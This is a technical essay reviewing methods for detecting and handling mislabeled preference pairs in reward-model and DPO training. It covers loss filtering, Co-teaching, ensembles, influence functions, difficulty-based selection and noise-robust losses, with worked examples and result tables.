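Filtering also changes the model used to filter. Suppose the labels favour the longer response in 60 of 100 pairs and the shorter one in the other 40, and the model can use only length. It learns to predict the longer response with probability 0.60. Pairs in which the shorter response won then have a loss of 0.92, and the rest have a loss of 0.51, so dropping the 20 highest-loss pairs removes only pairs in which the shorter response won.

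After training on the remaining 80 pairs, the model gives the longer response a probability of 0.75. The loss on the dropped pairs rises to 1.39. Their labels may all be correct, but they now look even more like errors, an effect researchers call confirmation bias.

The usual remedy comes from image classification. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) trains two networks together from different random starting weights. Each network trains on the images in a batch that have the lowest loss under the other network. If one network gives a mislabeled image a low loss, the other network trains on it, but may not share the first network's error.

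At first, both networks train on nearly every example, because they haven't yet memorized any errors. The share they drop rises by the same amount each epoch until it reaches the noise rate at epoch 10. If half the labels are wrong, each network trains on 95 percent of a batch in the first epoch and 50 percent from the tenth onward.

Han and colleagues compared this with a standard network and with one that filters its own data, a version of the earlier method MentorNet. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 over the last ten of 200 epochs.

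| Wrong labels | Standard | One network filters its own data | Two networks exchange data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, spread over all categories | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| 50%, spread over all categories | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| 45%, each category confused with one other | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |

The second network added less than three points when the errors were spread evenly, but more than 14 when they followed a pattern. Even with patterned errors, correct labels outnumbered wrong ones in every category, which may not be true of systematic annotator errors.

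The benefit also depends on the networks staying different. Yu, Han and colleagues (2019) point out in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?* that the two networks grow more alike over many epochs, until the method amounts to one network filtering its own data. Two reward models built on the same language model probably start out much more alike than two networks with random weights.

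### A moving loss threshold

Dropping a fixed share of each batch assumes that every batch contains about the same share of errors. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses a threshold on the loss instead. In its experiments, a reward model learns from comparisons of two short stretches of a simulated robot's behaviour while the robot learns from the reward model.

They derive the threshold by assuming that the model's loss would be at most ρ if every label were correct. The model then gives each correct label a probability of at least e^(−ρ), so a wrong label gets at most 1 − e^(−ρ), and its loss is at least

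−ln(1 − e^(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2

For ρ = 0.1, any wrong label has a loss of at least 2.35. However, the derivation assumes that the model already ranks the mislabelled pairs correctly. This is the ordering claim itself, so the formula isn't evidence for it.

In practice, ρ is the highest loss among the pairs the model trusted at its last update, and the threshold is

−ln ρ + 0.5ρ + βs

where s is the standard deviation of the losses and β falls from 3 to 1 during training. The last term allows for the robot's changing behaviour, since correct labels on unfamiliar behaviour can also have a high loss.

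RIME trains the reward model on pairs whose loss is below the lower threshold. If a pair's loss exceeds a fixed upper bound of 3 ln 10 (about 6.9), the model gives its label a probability below 0.001, so RIME reverses the label. RIME leaves pairs between the two limits out of that update.

A filter is of little use if the model knows nothing yet. Cheng and colleagues therefore give the reward model a warm start by training it to predict how unfamiliar each situation is to the robot, which requires no human labels. They tested the parts separately with 30 percent of the labels flipped, on a walking task with 1,000 comparisons and a button-pressing task with 20,000:

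| Method | Walking (total reward) | Button pressing (success rate) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no warm start | 431 | 22% |
| Warm start only | 483 | 26% |
| Filter only | 457 | 65% |
| Both | 741 | 80% |

With only 1,000 comparisons, the filter helped little without the warm start. Results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of about 140 to 190 for walking and 14 to 28 points for button pressing, so only the large gaps are meaningful.

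A simpler filter, which drops a growing share of the highest-loss pairs, up to 30%, scored 572 and 74% without a warm start. The moving threshold has no clear advantage over this filter.

Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME on real human errors. Five students with no background in robotics made 100 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40 percent of their labels disagreed with a scoring formula written by experts. The robot learned to do consecutive backflips with RIME and did much worse when trained on the same labels without filtering. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one task with very few labels, and the experiment measured the robot's performance rather than which labels the filter removed.

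*Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) applies the same two thresholds to labels from a vision-language model and sends some of the pairs that fall between them to people for labeling. They report that this halves the number of human labels needed on robotic tasks. It also avoids using an uncertain loss to decide whether a label is wrong.

### Ranking pairs with an ensemble

A single model's loss on a pair depends partly on chance, such as when the pair came up in training, and averaging over several models reduces this effect. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ranked the HH-RLHF training pairs by the average margin of their ten reward models, each trained in a different random order. For the pair in which an annotator preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of study advice, the average margin was −5.86 with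 a standard deviation of 0.75, so the order of training hardly affected the result.

They then divided the training pairs into ten equal groups by average margin and trained a new reward model on each group. The two groups with the lowest margins produced models that did worse than guessing on validation pairs, and the next two produced models close to chance. Models trained on the other six learned useful preferences. When Wang and colleagues reversed the labels in the lowest two groups and trained again, accuracy improved substantially.

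They conclude that these 20 percent of the labels are largely incorrect. But the same results could occur with no wrong labels, because a model trained only on pairs chosen for contradicting the majority will learn the opposite preference. In the length example above, a model trained only on the 40 pairs where the shorter response won would learn to prefer short responses. It would be right on about 40 percent of similar validation pairs, and reversing the 40 labels would raise this to 60 percent.

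The better evidence is that GPT-4 agreed with 16 percent of the human labels in the lowest-margin validation group, though GPT-4 and the ensemble may share biases. In Wang and colleagues' later tests, the standard reward model did better on the original validation labels, while models trained with reversed or softened labels did better overall when GPT-4's labels were included. These results also don't show whether the method removed annotator errors or replaced some of the annotators' preferences with ones closer to GPT-4's.

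Yeh and Li (*Clean First, Align Later*, 2025) independently tested the ensemble method on datasets without added flips. They trained eight reward models on each dataset and removed or reversed the labels with the lowest average margins. They then trained Llama 3 8B on the resulting data with DPO and scored its responses with a separate reward model.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Lowest-margin pairs removed | Their labels reversed |
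|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 6.33 | 5.25 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.89 | 4.11 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.48 | 6.13 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.53 | 5.21 |

Removing pairs helped slightly on three of the four datasets. Reversing labels worsened results on three and made no difference on the fourth. These scores are biased in favour of the ensemble method, because Yeh and Li tried removing or reversing 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the pairs and report the best result.

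Reversing labels is riskier than removing pairs because it helps only if more than half of the selected labels are wrong. If 40 percent are wrong, removing the pairs eliminates those errors, but reversing the labels makes 60 percent wrong. The 16 percent agreement with GPT-4 applies to the most extreme pairs, whereas a cut at 20 or 30 percent includes many pairs with margins near zero.

Yeh and Li got higher scores on all four datasets by removing pairs that a majority of six public reward models ranked against the label. They hadn't trained these models on the dataset being cleaned, so its errors should have affected the models less.

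### Two reward models and a sorted dataset

In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang and colleagues adapt Co-teaching to preference pairs and call the method collaborative reward modeling. At the start of each epoch, one of two reward models sorts all the training pairs from largest to smallest margin, so that easy pairs come first. Within each batch, both models compute the loss on every pair, and each trains on the low-loss pairs that the other selected. With 40 percent of the labels flipped, the models drop 30 percent of each batch.

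Sorting is meant to keep the two models at a similar level before they reach the difficult pairs. Zhang and colleagues argue that without sorting, both models have already learned from wrong labels by then and can pass their mistakes to each other.

They tested each part on HH-RLHF. The table gives overall accuracy on RewardBench.

| Method | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
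| Standard reward model | 66.53% | 65.78% | 64.42% |
| One model filters its own data | 71.24% | 70.39% | 67.56% |
| One model, sorted pairs, no filter | 73.72% | 72.62% | 71.50% |
| Two models exchange unsorted pairs | 75.06% | 74.11% | 72.25% |
| Full method | 77.63% | 76.19% | 74.36% |

Sorting alone beat self-filtering at every noise level, by almost four points with 40 percent of labels flipped, even though it removes no pairs. Sorting accounts for about seven of the ten points the full method gained over the standard model. Self-filtering still beat the standard model, so confirmation bias reduced its benefit but didn't eliminate it. The paper doesn't specify whether the self-filtering model also received sorted pairs. If it did, filtering made the result worse than sorting alone.

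It isn't obvious why sorting helps so much. A new reward model starts with no meaningful ranking, so the order can't be informative until the second epoch. From then on, labels that contradict the model's current scores come together at the end of each epoch instead of being mixed in with the others.

Sorting also appears to weaken the filter. If the batches follow the sorted order, as the published algorithm implies, the flipped labels are concentrated in the last batches, but the models still drop only 30 percent of each batch. Suppose 400 of 1,000 pairs have flipped labels, and 332 of those are among the 400 pairs with the lowest margins. The models can drop at most 120 of those 400 lowest-margin pairs, so at least 212 flipped labels stay in training. Dropping 30 percent of the whole dataset at once could remove up to 300 flipped labels.

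Results varied widely between categories, which the overall scores don't show. With 40 percent of labels flipped, the full method raised accuracy from 72.5 to 86.2 percent on reasoning and from 81.4 to 85.2 percent on ordinary chat, but lowered it from 71.2 to 68.9 percent on safety and from 44.1 to 34.9 percent on difficult chat. A plain average of the four categories would rise only from 67.3 to 68.8 percent, but the published overall score isn't a plain average.

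On held-out HH-RLHF pairs, the method improved accuracy by 4.3 points with no labels flipped but by only 1.1 points with 40 percent flipped. The gain was largest without flips on both tests, whereas we'd expect it to grow with the number of flipped labels if the method worked mainly by removing them. Removing natural errors could explain part of the gain without flips, but sorting and filtering may also help for reasons unrelated to wrong labels.

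### How many wrong labels does the loss catch?

The detection figures are more direct. In the earlier test with 40 percent of the labels flipped, 78 percent of the standard model's highest-loss pairs were flipped ones, and the collaborative method raised this to 83 percent. For a dataset of 1,000 pairs, this means:

| Which 400 pairs are removed | Flipped pairs removed | Flipped pairs among the 600 kept |
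|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 160 | 240 (40%) |
| Highest loss, standard model | 312 | 88 (15%) |
| Highest loss, collaborative method | 332 | 68 (11%) |

By the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule used earlier, the original 1,000 pairs are equivalent to about 40 clean ones. The 600 pairs kept by the standard model are equivalent to about 300 clean pairs, and those kept by the collaborative method to about 360. So a developer could get most of the benefit by training an ordinary reward model once, removing the high-loss pairs and training again. The estimates for the filtered sets are probably too high, because the remaining flipped labels are the ones with low loss, and they may share a pattern.

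Detection gets harder when errors are rarer. In this example, the standard model catches 78 percent of the flipped labels and removes 88 of the 600 correct ones, or about 15 percent. If only 50 of 1,000 labels were wrong and these rates stayed the same, the filter would catch 39 wrong labels and remove about 139 correct ones, so only 22 percent of the removed labels would be wrong. A model trained on cleaner data should be better at separating wrong labels from correct ones, but the 78 percent figure can't be applied to a dataset with few errors.

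### Choosing how much to remove

All of these filters need a cut-off. Han and colleagues assume that developers know the noise rate or can infer it from validation data, but the best cut-off may differ from the noise rate. On handwritten digits with 45 percent of the labels wrong, Co-teaching reached 87.6 percent accuracy when it dropped 45 percent of the examples, 97.9 percent when it dropped about 56 percent, and 69.5 percent when it dropped about 68 percent.

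When Zhang and colleagues flipped 40 percent of the labels, dropping 30 percent of each batch gave a RewardBench score of 74.36 percent, while dropping 10 or 40 percent gave just under 70 percent. They chose the cut-off for each experiment knowing how many labels they had flipped.

For real data, they suggest relabelling a random 5 percent, which is about 8,000 pairs for HH-RLHF. That would keep the sampling error to around one percentage point, though the estimated noise rate would still include differences in taste. The same pairs could also be used to test the filter, by checking whether the new labels disagree with the old ones more often on high-loss pairs.

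The extra computation is moderate. Training two collaborating 3-billion-parameter models took 2.6 times the computation, twice the memory and 2.2 times the time of training one. Developers keep only the better model after training, so using it takes no extra computation. Training a single 7-billion-parameter model took 2.33 times the computation and 2.4 times the time of training the single small one. Without added flips, the larger model scored 73.0 percent on RewardBench, compared with 77.2 percent for the collaborative method. Wang and colleagues' ensemble needs far more computation, since it requires ten training runs before the final one.

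### From random flips to real errors

Random flips are the easiest errors for a loss filter to find, because most of them contradict the patterns in the other labels. A systematic error such as the leap-year label can have a low loss from early in training, and it will probably also have a low loss under a second model trained on the same data.

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of finding labels they had deliberately reversed. They took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and made every label in a random fifth favour the longer response, which reversed 6.56 percent of all labels. In another version, they reversed 4.17 percent of the labels to favour the more sycophantic response. They trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B for four epochs on each version.

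One of these ranks pairs by how low a probability the model gives to the label, which produces the same order as ranking by loss. It ranked a randomly chosen reversed label above a randomly chosen unmodified one 61.6 percent of the time for length and 58.5 percent for sycophancy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For Zhang and colleagues' random flips, the equivalent figure for the standard model is probably at least 82 percent, judging from the shares of flipped and correct labels it removes. Some of the difference may come from Min and colleagues' longer training, which gave their model more time to memorize the reversed labels.

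Their own method uses influence functions, which estimate how a small increase in the weight of one training pair would change the loss on a separate validation set:

influence of pair i = −(∇L_val)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇loss_i

Here ∇loss_i is the gradient of the pair's loss, and ∇L_val is the gradient of the validation loss. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse accounts for how much the loss on the rest of the data rises when the parameters move in each direction. A positive value means the pair makes the model worse on the validation set. The leap-year pair could therefore stand out despite its low loss, because training on it makes the model worse on validation pairs in which a short answer is rightly preferred.

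Influence ranked a reversed label above an unmodified one 80.0 percent of the time for length and 71.1 percent for sycophancy. But to catch 80 percent of the 984 labels reversed for length, a developer using influence would also have to flag about 4,700 unmodified pairs. With the loss, they would have to flag nearly 9,000.

Using the method also requires knowing what to look for. The validation set for length contained only pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, so a high influence partly means that a pair trains the model to favor long responses, whether or not the pair's label is wrong. Fifty validation pairs were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. The figure for length fell to 62.0 percent when the validation pairs came from HelpSteer2. Computing the influence of 100,000 pairs took about 11 hours, almost all of it spent calculating and compressing their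 gradients.

Min and colleagues then applied the method to original HH-RLHF labels and had people check the results by hand:

| Pairs checked | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the highest influence | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 chosen at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The labels flagged by the method were wrong at more than three times the base rate, but more than half of them were right or debatable. The random sample also directly estimates how many labels in the helpfulness data are wrong, but with only 100 pairs, the true figure could be anywhere from about 7 to 21 percent.

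Small-loss selection for reward models doesn't seem to have had a comparable test. Wang and colleagues checked their ranking with GPT-4 rather than with people. Cheng and colleagues used data with real human errors but didn't report which ones their filter found. It would take little work to have people check 100 high-loss pairs and 100 random ones without knowing which were which.

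## What does filtering discard, and do other remedies do better?

Filtering by loss can delete minority views along with errors. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs like the condolence notes, with 70 labels favouring the warm note and 30 the restrained one. A reward model that has learned this split gives the majority labels a loss of 0.36 and the minority labels a loss of 1.20. Dropping the 30 pairs with the highest loss therefore deletes every minority label. The remaining labels are unanimous, so further training pushes the model's probability for the warm note from 0.70 towards 1, and training a language model on its scores then discourages restrained notes much more strongly.

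Filtering can also discard correct labels that depend on subtle distinctions. If one of two good proofs has a small gap that the model can't yet detect, the margin between their scores is near zero and the loss is about 0.69, higher than on most pairs. Correct labels that go against a bias are even more likely to be discarded, because their loss can be as high as that of an annotator's slip.

### Are difficult pairs worth keeping?

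Researchers who sort preference pairs by difficulty disagree about what to do with the hard ones. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, recommend dropping them. To rank the pairs, they split a dataset in half at random, trained a model on each half with DPO and computed its loss on the other half. They did this three times and averaged the losses for each pair. No model scored a pair it had trained on, so memorizing a pair couldn't have lowered its loss.

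They also measured learning order directly, by recording the training step after which each of 300 test pairs kept a margin above 0.4 across 40 DPO runs with four language models. The order was fairly stable across runs, even with different training data, and closely matched the ranking by loss. But since these pairs were held out of training, the order reflects how easily a model can predict a label from other pairs, not when it memorizes one.

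Training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback instead of all of it raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 12.5 to 28.9 percent for Mistral 7B and from 15.5 to 25.3 percent for Llama 3 8B. To test whether the hard pairs were mislabelled, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40 percent of a smaller dataset, Argilla. Performance still fell when training reached those pairs, so the researchers concluded that wrong labels aren't the main cause. Reversing the labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong, so the test makes it unlikely that most were wrong, but many still could be.

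Larger models provide better evidence that some hard pairs are sound. The best share of Argilla to keep rose from 64 percent for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81 percent for one with 14 billion, presumably because a larger model can learn distinctions that a smaller one can't.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses. When the benchmark corrects for length, the gains shrink from 16.4 to 12.0 points for Mistral and from 9.8 to 6.7 for Llama. We'd expect this if the discarded half contained many of the examples in which the shorter response was preferred, but they didn't check whether it did.

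Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite, keeping only the hardest 10 percent of pairs. They computed each pair's implicit reward margin with a Llama 3 model that had already been through DPO, then selected the pairs with the smallest margins. They argue that pairs with margins near zero teach a model the most. However, they rank by signed value, so a margin of −5 comes before a margin of 0. If the Llama model disagrees with the labels on at least 10 percent of the pairs, it disagrees with the label of every selected pair, and a loss filter would delete these pairs first.

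They trained reward models based on Gemma 2 2B with the Bradley-Terry loss. The table gives total accuracy on RewardBench.

| Dataset | Selected 10% | Random 10% | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |
| HH-RLHF | 70.5% | 68.0% | 71.1% |

Training on the selected pairs always worked better than training on a random tenth of the data, but it beat training on the full dataset only on SHP, by half a point. On Skywork-Reward, using the selected pairs instead of the full dataset raised accuracy on difficult chat pairs from 68.9 to 77.9 percent but lowered accuracy on reasoning from 83.5 to 61.4 percent. Many of the difficult chat pairs contain a good answer and a worse one that looks better on the surface, so the gain on them is consistent with the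 selected pairs containing exceptions to shallow rules.

A model trained only on wrong labels would score below 50 percent, so most of the selected labels can't be wrong. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that reward models trained on the lowest-margin tenths of HH-RLHF did worse than guessing. But Wang and colleagues' ensemble had trained on those same labels, so its lowest margins marked pairs that contradicted the dataset's own patterns. Qi and colleagues used a ready-made model whose implicit reward adds up over every word of a response, so a low margin may reflect length or wording. The tests also differed, since Wang and colleagues used held-out HH-RLHF pairs.

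Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, keep the hard pairs but train on them differently. They measure difficulty by the gap between the ratings a language model gave the two responses when the dataset was built. Their method, MixDPO, applies the DPO loss to pairs with larger gaps, easiest first. For the closest pairs, about 12 percent of UltraFeedback, it switches to supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the chosen response and ignores the rejected one.

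With Llama 3 8B, MixDPO had a length-controlled win rate of 14.4 percent, compared with 9.4 for DPO and 8.9 for Gao and colleagues' method. The raw rates were 36.7, 16.8 and 30.4 percent respectively, which means that much of the raw gain again comes from longer responses. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark, MixDPO did worse than DPO, at 16.6 percent against 20.4. When Pang and colleagues applied imitation to about half of the dataset, the length-controlled rate fell to 3.8 percent. Imitation therefore seems to suit only near-ties, and the labels on moderately close pairs are worth learning from.

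### Why the results disagree

| | Gao and colleagues | Qi and colleagues | Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of difficulty | Loss under models trained on the rest of the data | Margin under a ready-made DPO model | Gap between a language model's ratings |
| Hard pairs | Near-ties and labels that contradict the models | Mostly labels that contradict the model | Near-ties only |
| Treatment | Drop the hardest half | Keep only the hardest 10% | Imitate the chosen response |
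| What they trained | Language models (DPO) | Reward models and language models (DPO) | Language models (DPO) |

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a hard pair. MixDPO uses the rating gap, which can't be negative because the higher-rated response is always the chosen one. If the rater wrongly gave the leap-year paragraph a much higher score than "366", MixDPO would treat the pair as easy. Under the other two definitions, a pair is hard if its label contradicts the model, even if the choice is obvious to a person.

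The experiments also make different comparisons, so their findings can both be true. Gao and colleagues found that adding hard pairs to easy ones lowers performance, while Qi and colleagues found that hard pairs alone work better than an equal number of random ones. Qi and colleagues also tested Gao and colleagues' method, but they kept only 10 percent of the data, whereas Gao and colleagues keep half or more. Using fewer pairs can also help in itself. In Qi and colleagues' DPO experiments, a random tenth of the pairs gave a slightly higher raw win rate than the full set on three of four datasets.

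When two responses are very similar, DPO can lower the probability of both, including the chosen one. Pang and colleagues give this as a reason close pairs hurt DPO. A separate reward model doesn't have this problem because it doesn't generate text, so the DPO results are weak grounds for removing close pairs from its training data. It also can't imitate a response, so the nearest equivalent to MixDPO would be a soft label near 0.5.

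None of the three papers reports asking people to relabel the hard pairs. A language model supplied the UltraFeedback ratings, so the results on that dataset provide little evidence about minority opinions among people.

### Changing the loss instead of the data

Some methods keep every pair and change how the loss treats its label. Let L(m) be the Bradley-Terry loss at margin m, and let ε be the noise rate. Label smoothing assumes that each label has a probability ε of being wrong:

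smoothed loss = (1 − ε) L(m) + ε L(−m)

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, point out that this gives a biased estimate of the loss on clean labels. They propose a noise-corrected loss, which they developed for DPO and extended to reward models:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) L(m) − ε L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose 20 percent of labels are flipped and the model correctly favours the better response by 2 points. With a clean label, the ordinary loss would be 0.13. The corrected loss is −0.54 if the label is right and 2.79 if it is flipped, which averages to 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 = 0.13. The correction therefore cancels the errors on average without identifying which labels are wrong.

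Because L(−m) = L(m) + m, smoothing adds εm to the ordinary loss and so discourages large margins. The correction subtracts εm/(1 − 2ε), which encourages large margins, yet it prevents memorization in the 100-pair example. Ordinary training fits the flipped labels after about 240 steps, and smoothing eventually gives every pair a margin of 1.39, including the flipped ones. With the corrected loss, the clean majority keeps increasing the shared weight, and the margin on flipped pairs settles at about −2.7, so the model never fits them. However, the shared weight grows without limit, so training still needs a stopping point or a cap on the scores.

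This works only if the assumed ε is about right. If the developer assumes 10 percent noise when the true rate is 20 percent, the margin on flipped pairs settles at about +0.6, and the model still fits the errors. Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known noise rate in their proofs and tune it on held-out data in practice. By their analysis, noise still raises the number of pairs needed by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², so the correction removes the bias but doesn't restore the lost information.

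One experiment flipped 40 percent of the labels on pairs of film reviews and trained reward models to favour positive reviews. Language models trained on those reward models earned an average true reward of 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the correction, compared with 0.99 on clean data. With DPO, the ordinary loss scored 0.88, smoothing 0.83 and the correction 0.99. On HH-RLHF, where the noise rate is unknown, an assumed rate of 10 percent worked best. The win rate of Llama 2 7B then improved over its starting point by 51 percent with the correction, 46 percent with ordinary DPO and 39 percent with smoothing.

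Symmetric losses don't require a noise rate. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) is the same constant K for every margin. One example is the sigmoid loss, ℓ(m) = σ(−m), for which K is 1. If labels flip with probability ε, the expected loss is

(1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m) = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(m) + εK

Noise shrinks a symmetric loss and shifts it by a constant, so the same model has the lowest loss with or without noise, provided ε is below one half. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this to argue that any two reward models rank in the same order under noisy labels as under clean ones. They also show that RLHF can improve a language model if the reward model orders all responses correctly, even if the sizes of its scores are wrong.

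Nishimori and colleagues extend the guarantee to errors that are more common when the better response is in one position than in the other, such as those caused by a habit of clicking the first answer. Swapping the two responses reverses the label, so they average the two error rates into one. This works only if a response's position is unrelated to its content. They give annotators who favour GPT-4 over an older model as an example of the errors they have in mind, but the guarantee can fail in that case. Suppose GPT-4's response always comes first, each model is better half the time, and annotators mislabel 40 percent of the pairs that the older model should win but none of the others. A reward model that judges quality correctly 70 percent of the time, whichever model is better, disagrees with 38 percent of the labels. One that always favours GPT-4's style is right only half the time but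 disagrees with 30 percent of the labels, so the worse reward model fits the labels better.

The sigmoid loss also acts somewhat like a soft filter. At a margin of −2, the gradient of a pair's loss with respect to its margin has a magnitude of 0.10, compared with 0.88 under the Bradley-Terry loss. Labels that strongly contradict the model's predictions therefore have little effect on training, even when they are correct, as with the preference for "No." over three paragraphs.

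Keeping every pair doesn't necessarily protect minority views. The next table shows, for each loss, the probability that a model would assign to the majority's choice in a group of similar pairs if ε were 0.2 and the model memorized nothing.

| Group of pairs | Ordinary | Smoothed | Corrected | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% random flips, one response clearly better | 0.80 | 0.68 | towards 1 | towards 1 |
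| 70–30 split in taste | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.83 | towards 1 |
| 60% of labels favour a longer but worse answer | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.67 | towards 1 |

The corrected and sigmoid losses recover the clean preference in the first group, but they exaggerate the majority's taste in the second and the annotators' systematic error in the third. Smoothing weakens all three preferences.

### Errors that depend on the content

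A correction for the third group would need an error rate specific to that group, which generally can't be estimated from the labels alone. Suppose 70 percent of the labels in a group of similar pairs favour the longer response. The longer response may be better, with annotators making mistakes 30 percent of the time. The shorter one may be better, with annotators misled by length 70 percent of the time. It's also possible that nobody made a mistake and annotators have different tastes. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because all three situations produce the same ones. A single error rate for the whole dataset is easier to estimate, because a group with 98 percent agreement would show that the rate is at most about 2 percent.

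Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, therefore add a small set of trusted labels from expert audits or repeated annotation. Their reward model trains on single responses labelled good or bad. A second network estimates two error rates for each response x: μ(x), the chance that annotators label it bad if it is good, and ν(x), the chance that they label it good if it is bad. From these and the observed label r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, the method computes an estimate of the true label:

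estimated label = (r − ν(x)) / (1 − μ(x) − ν(x))

The method then compares the estimated labels with the trusted ones using optimal transport, which matches two sets of examples so that the total difference between them is as small as possible. This difference depends on both the labels and the meaning of the texts. Training adjusts the estimated error rates to reduce the total, so a trusted label on one response influences the estimates for similar responses. Finally, the reward model trains with a version of the corrected loss that uses each response's own two error rates.

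SelectiveRM, the method in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, also uses optimal transport but needs no trusted labels. It matches the labelled examples to the reward model's own predictions, but only a fixed share of the examples has to be matched. With 40 percent noise, that share would be about 60 percent. Examples whose labels clash with the predictions for similar responses are left unmatched and have no effect on that update. SelectiveRM is therefore also a filter, so the objection about minority views and rare exceptions applies to it. According to the paper, the method may perform poorly when errors resemble systematic patterns in the correct labels.

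Pan and colleagues tested both methods on three datasets with simulated errors whose probability depended on the response. They kept 5 percent of the training data clean for CleanRM. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
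| Co-teaching | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM with a single error rate | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Estimating a separate rate for each response accounts for most of CleanRM's advantage. CleanRM also led to safer language models. Qwen3-8B scored 0.79 on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with CleanRM and 0.67 with an ordinary reward model.

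The test favoured Pan and colleagues' method in some ways. A reward model's predictions determined which labels to flip, so a similar network could probably learn the error pattern more easily than real annotators' mistakes. Training ran for up to 600 epochs, which gives the ordinary method far more time to memorize errors than a single epoch would. Pan and colleagues leave extending the method from single responses to pairs for future work. At 5 percent, a dataset of 100,000 responses would also need 5,000 trusted labels.

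CleanRM learns whatever standard its trusted labels follow. Pan and colleagues illustrate noise with two appropriate replies, one offering practical help and the other empathy. They say neither quality matters more in general, but they treat the practical reply as the true preference, so a vote for empathy counts as an error. If the people who supply the trusted labels share one view on such questions, the correction will remove the other view from the reward model, even though it deletes no pairs.

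### A check before deleting pairs

Before deleting flagged pairs, a developer can have people relabel a random sample of them alongside unflagged pairs, without telling them which pairs were flagged or showing them the original labels at first. With 200 flagged pairs in the sample, the estimated share of wrong labels has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. For a topic with only 50 of those pairs, the margin is about 14 points.

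Each pair needs several new judgments, and even five may not distinguish an error from a minority preference. If 95 percent of careful annotators would reject a label, at least four of five will reject it 98 percent of the time. But if the label reflects the view of a 30 percent minority, at least four of five will still reject it 53 percent of the time. It therefore helps to show annotators the original choice after they have made their own, and to ask whether it is a mistake or a reasonable preference.

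The developer should then break the results down by the original annotators' group. Suppose one group supplied 100 of 1,000 pairs but 50 of the 200 flagged ones. Deleting every flagged pair would remove half of that group's data and only 17 percent of everyone else's. Some of the new annotators should come from the same group. If they tend to agree with the original labels while the other new annotators reject them, the filter has probably found a difference in preferences. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models had to memorize more labels from users with less formal education, which suggests that such imbalances are a real risk.

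Topics matter for the same reason. If 80 percent of the flagged labels on arithmetic questions are wrong, deleting those pairs is reasonable, and reversing the labels may be better. But deleting the flagged pairs on creative writing would remove more than twice as many correct labels as errors if only 30 percent of those labels are wrong.
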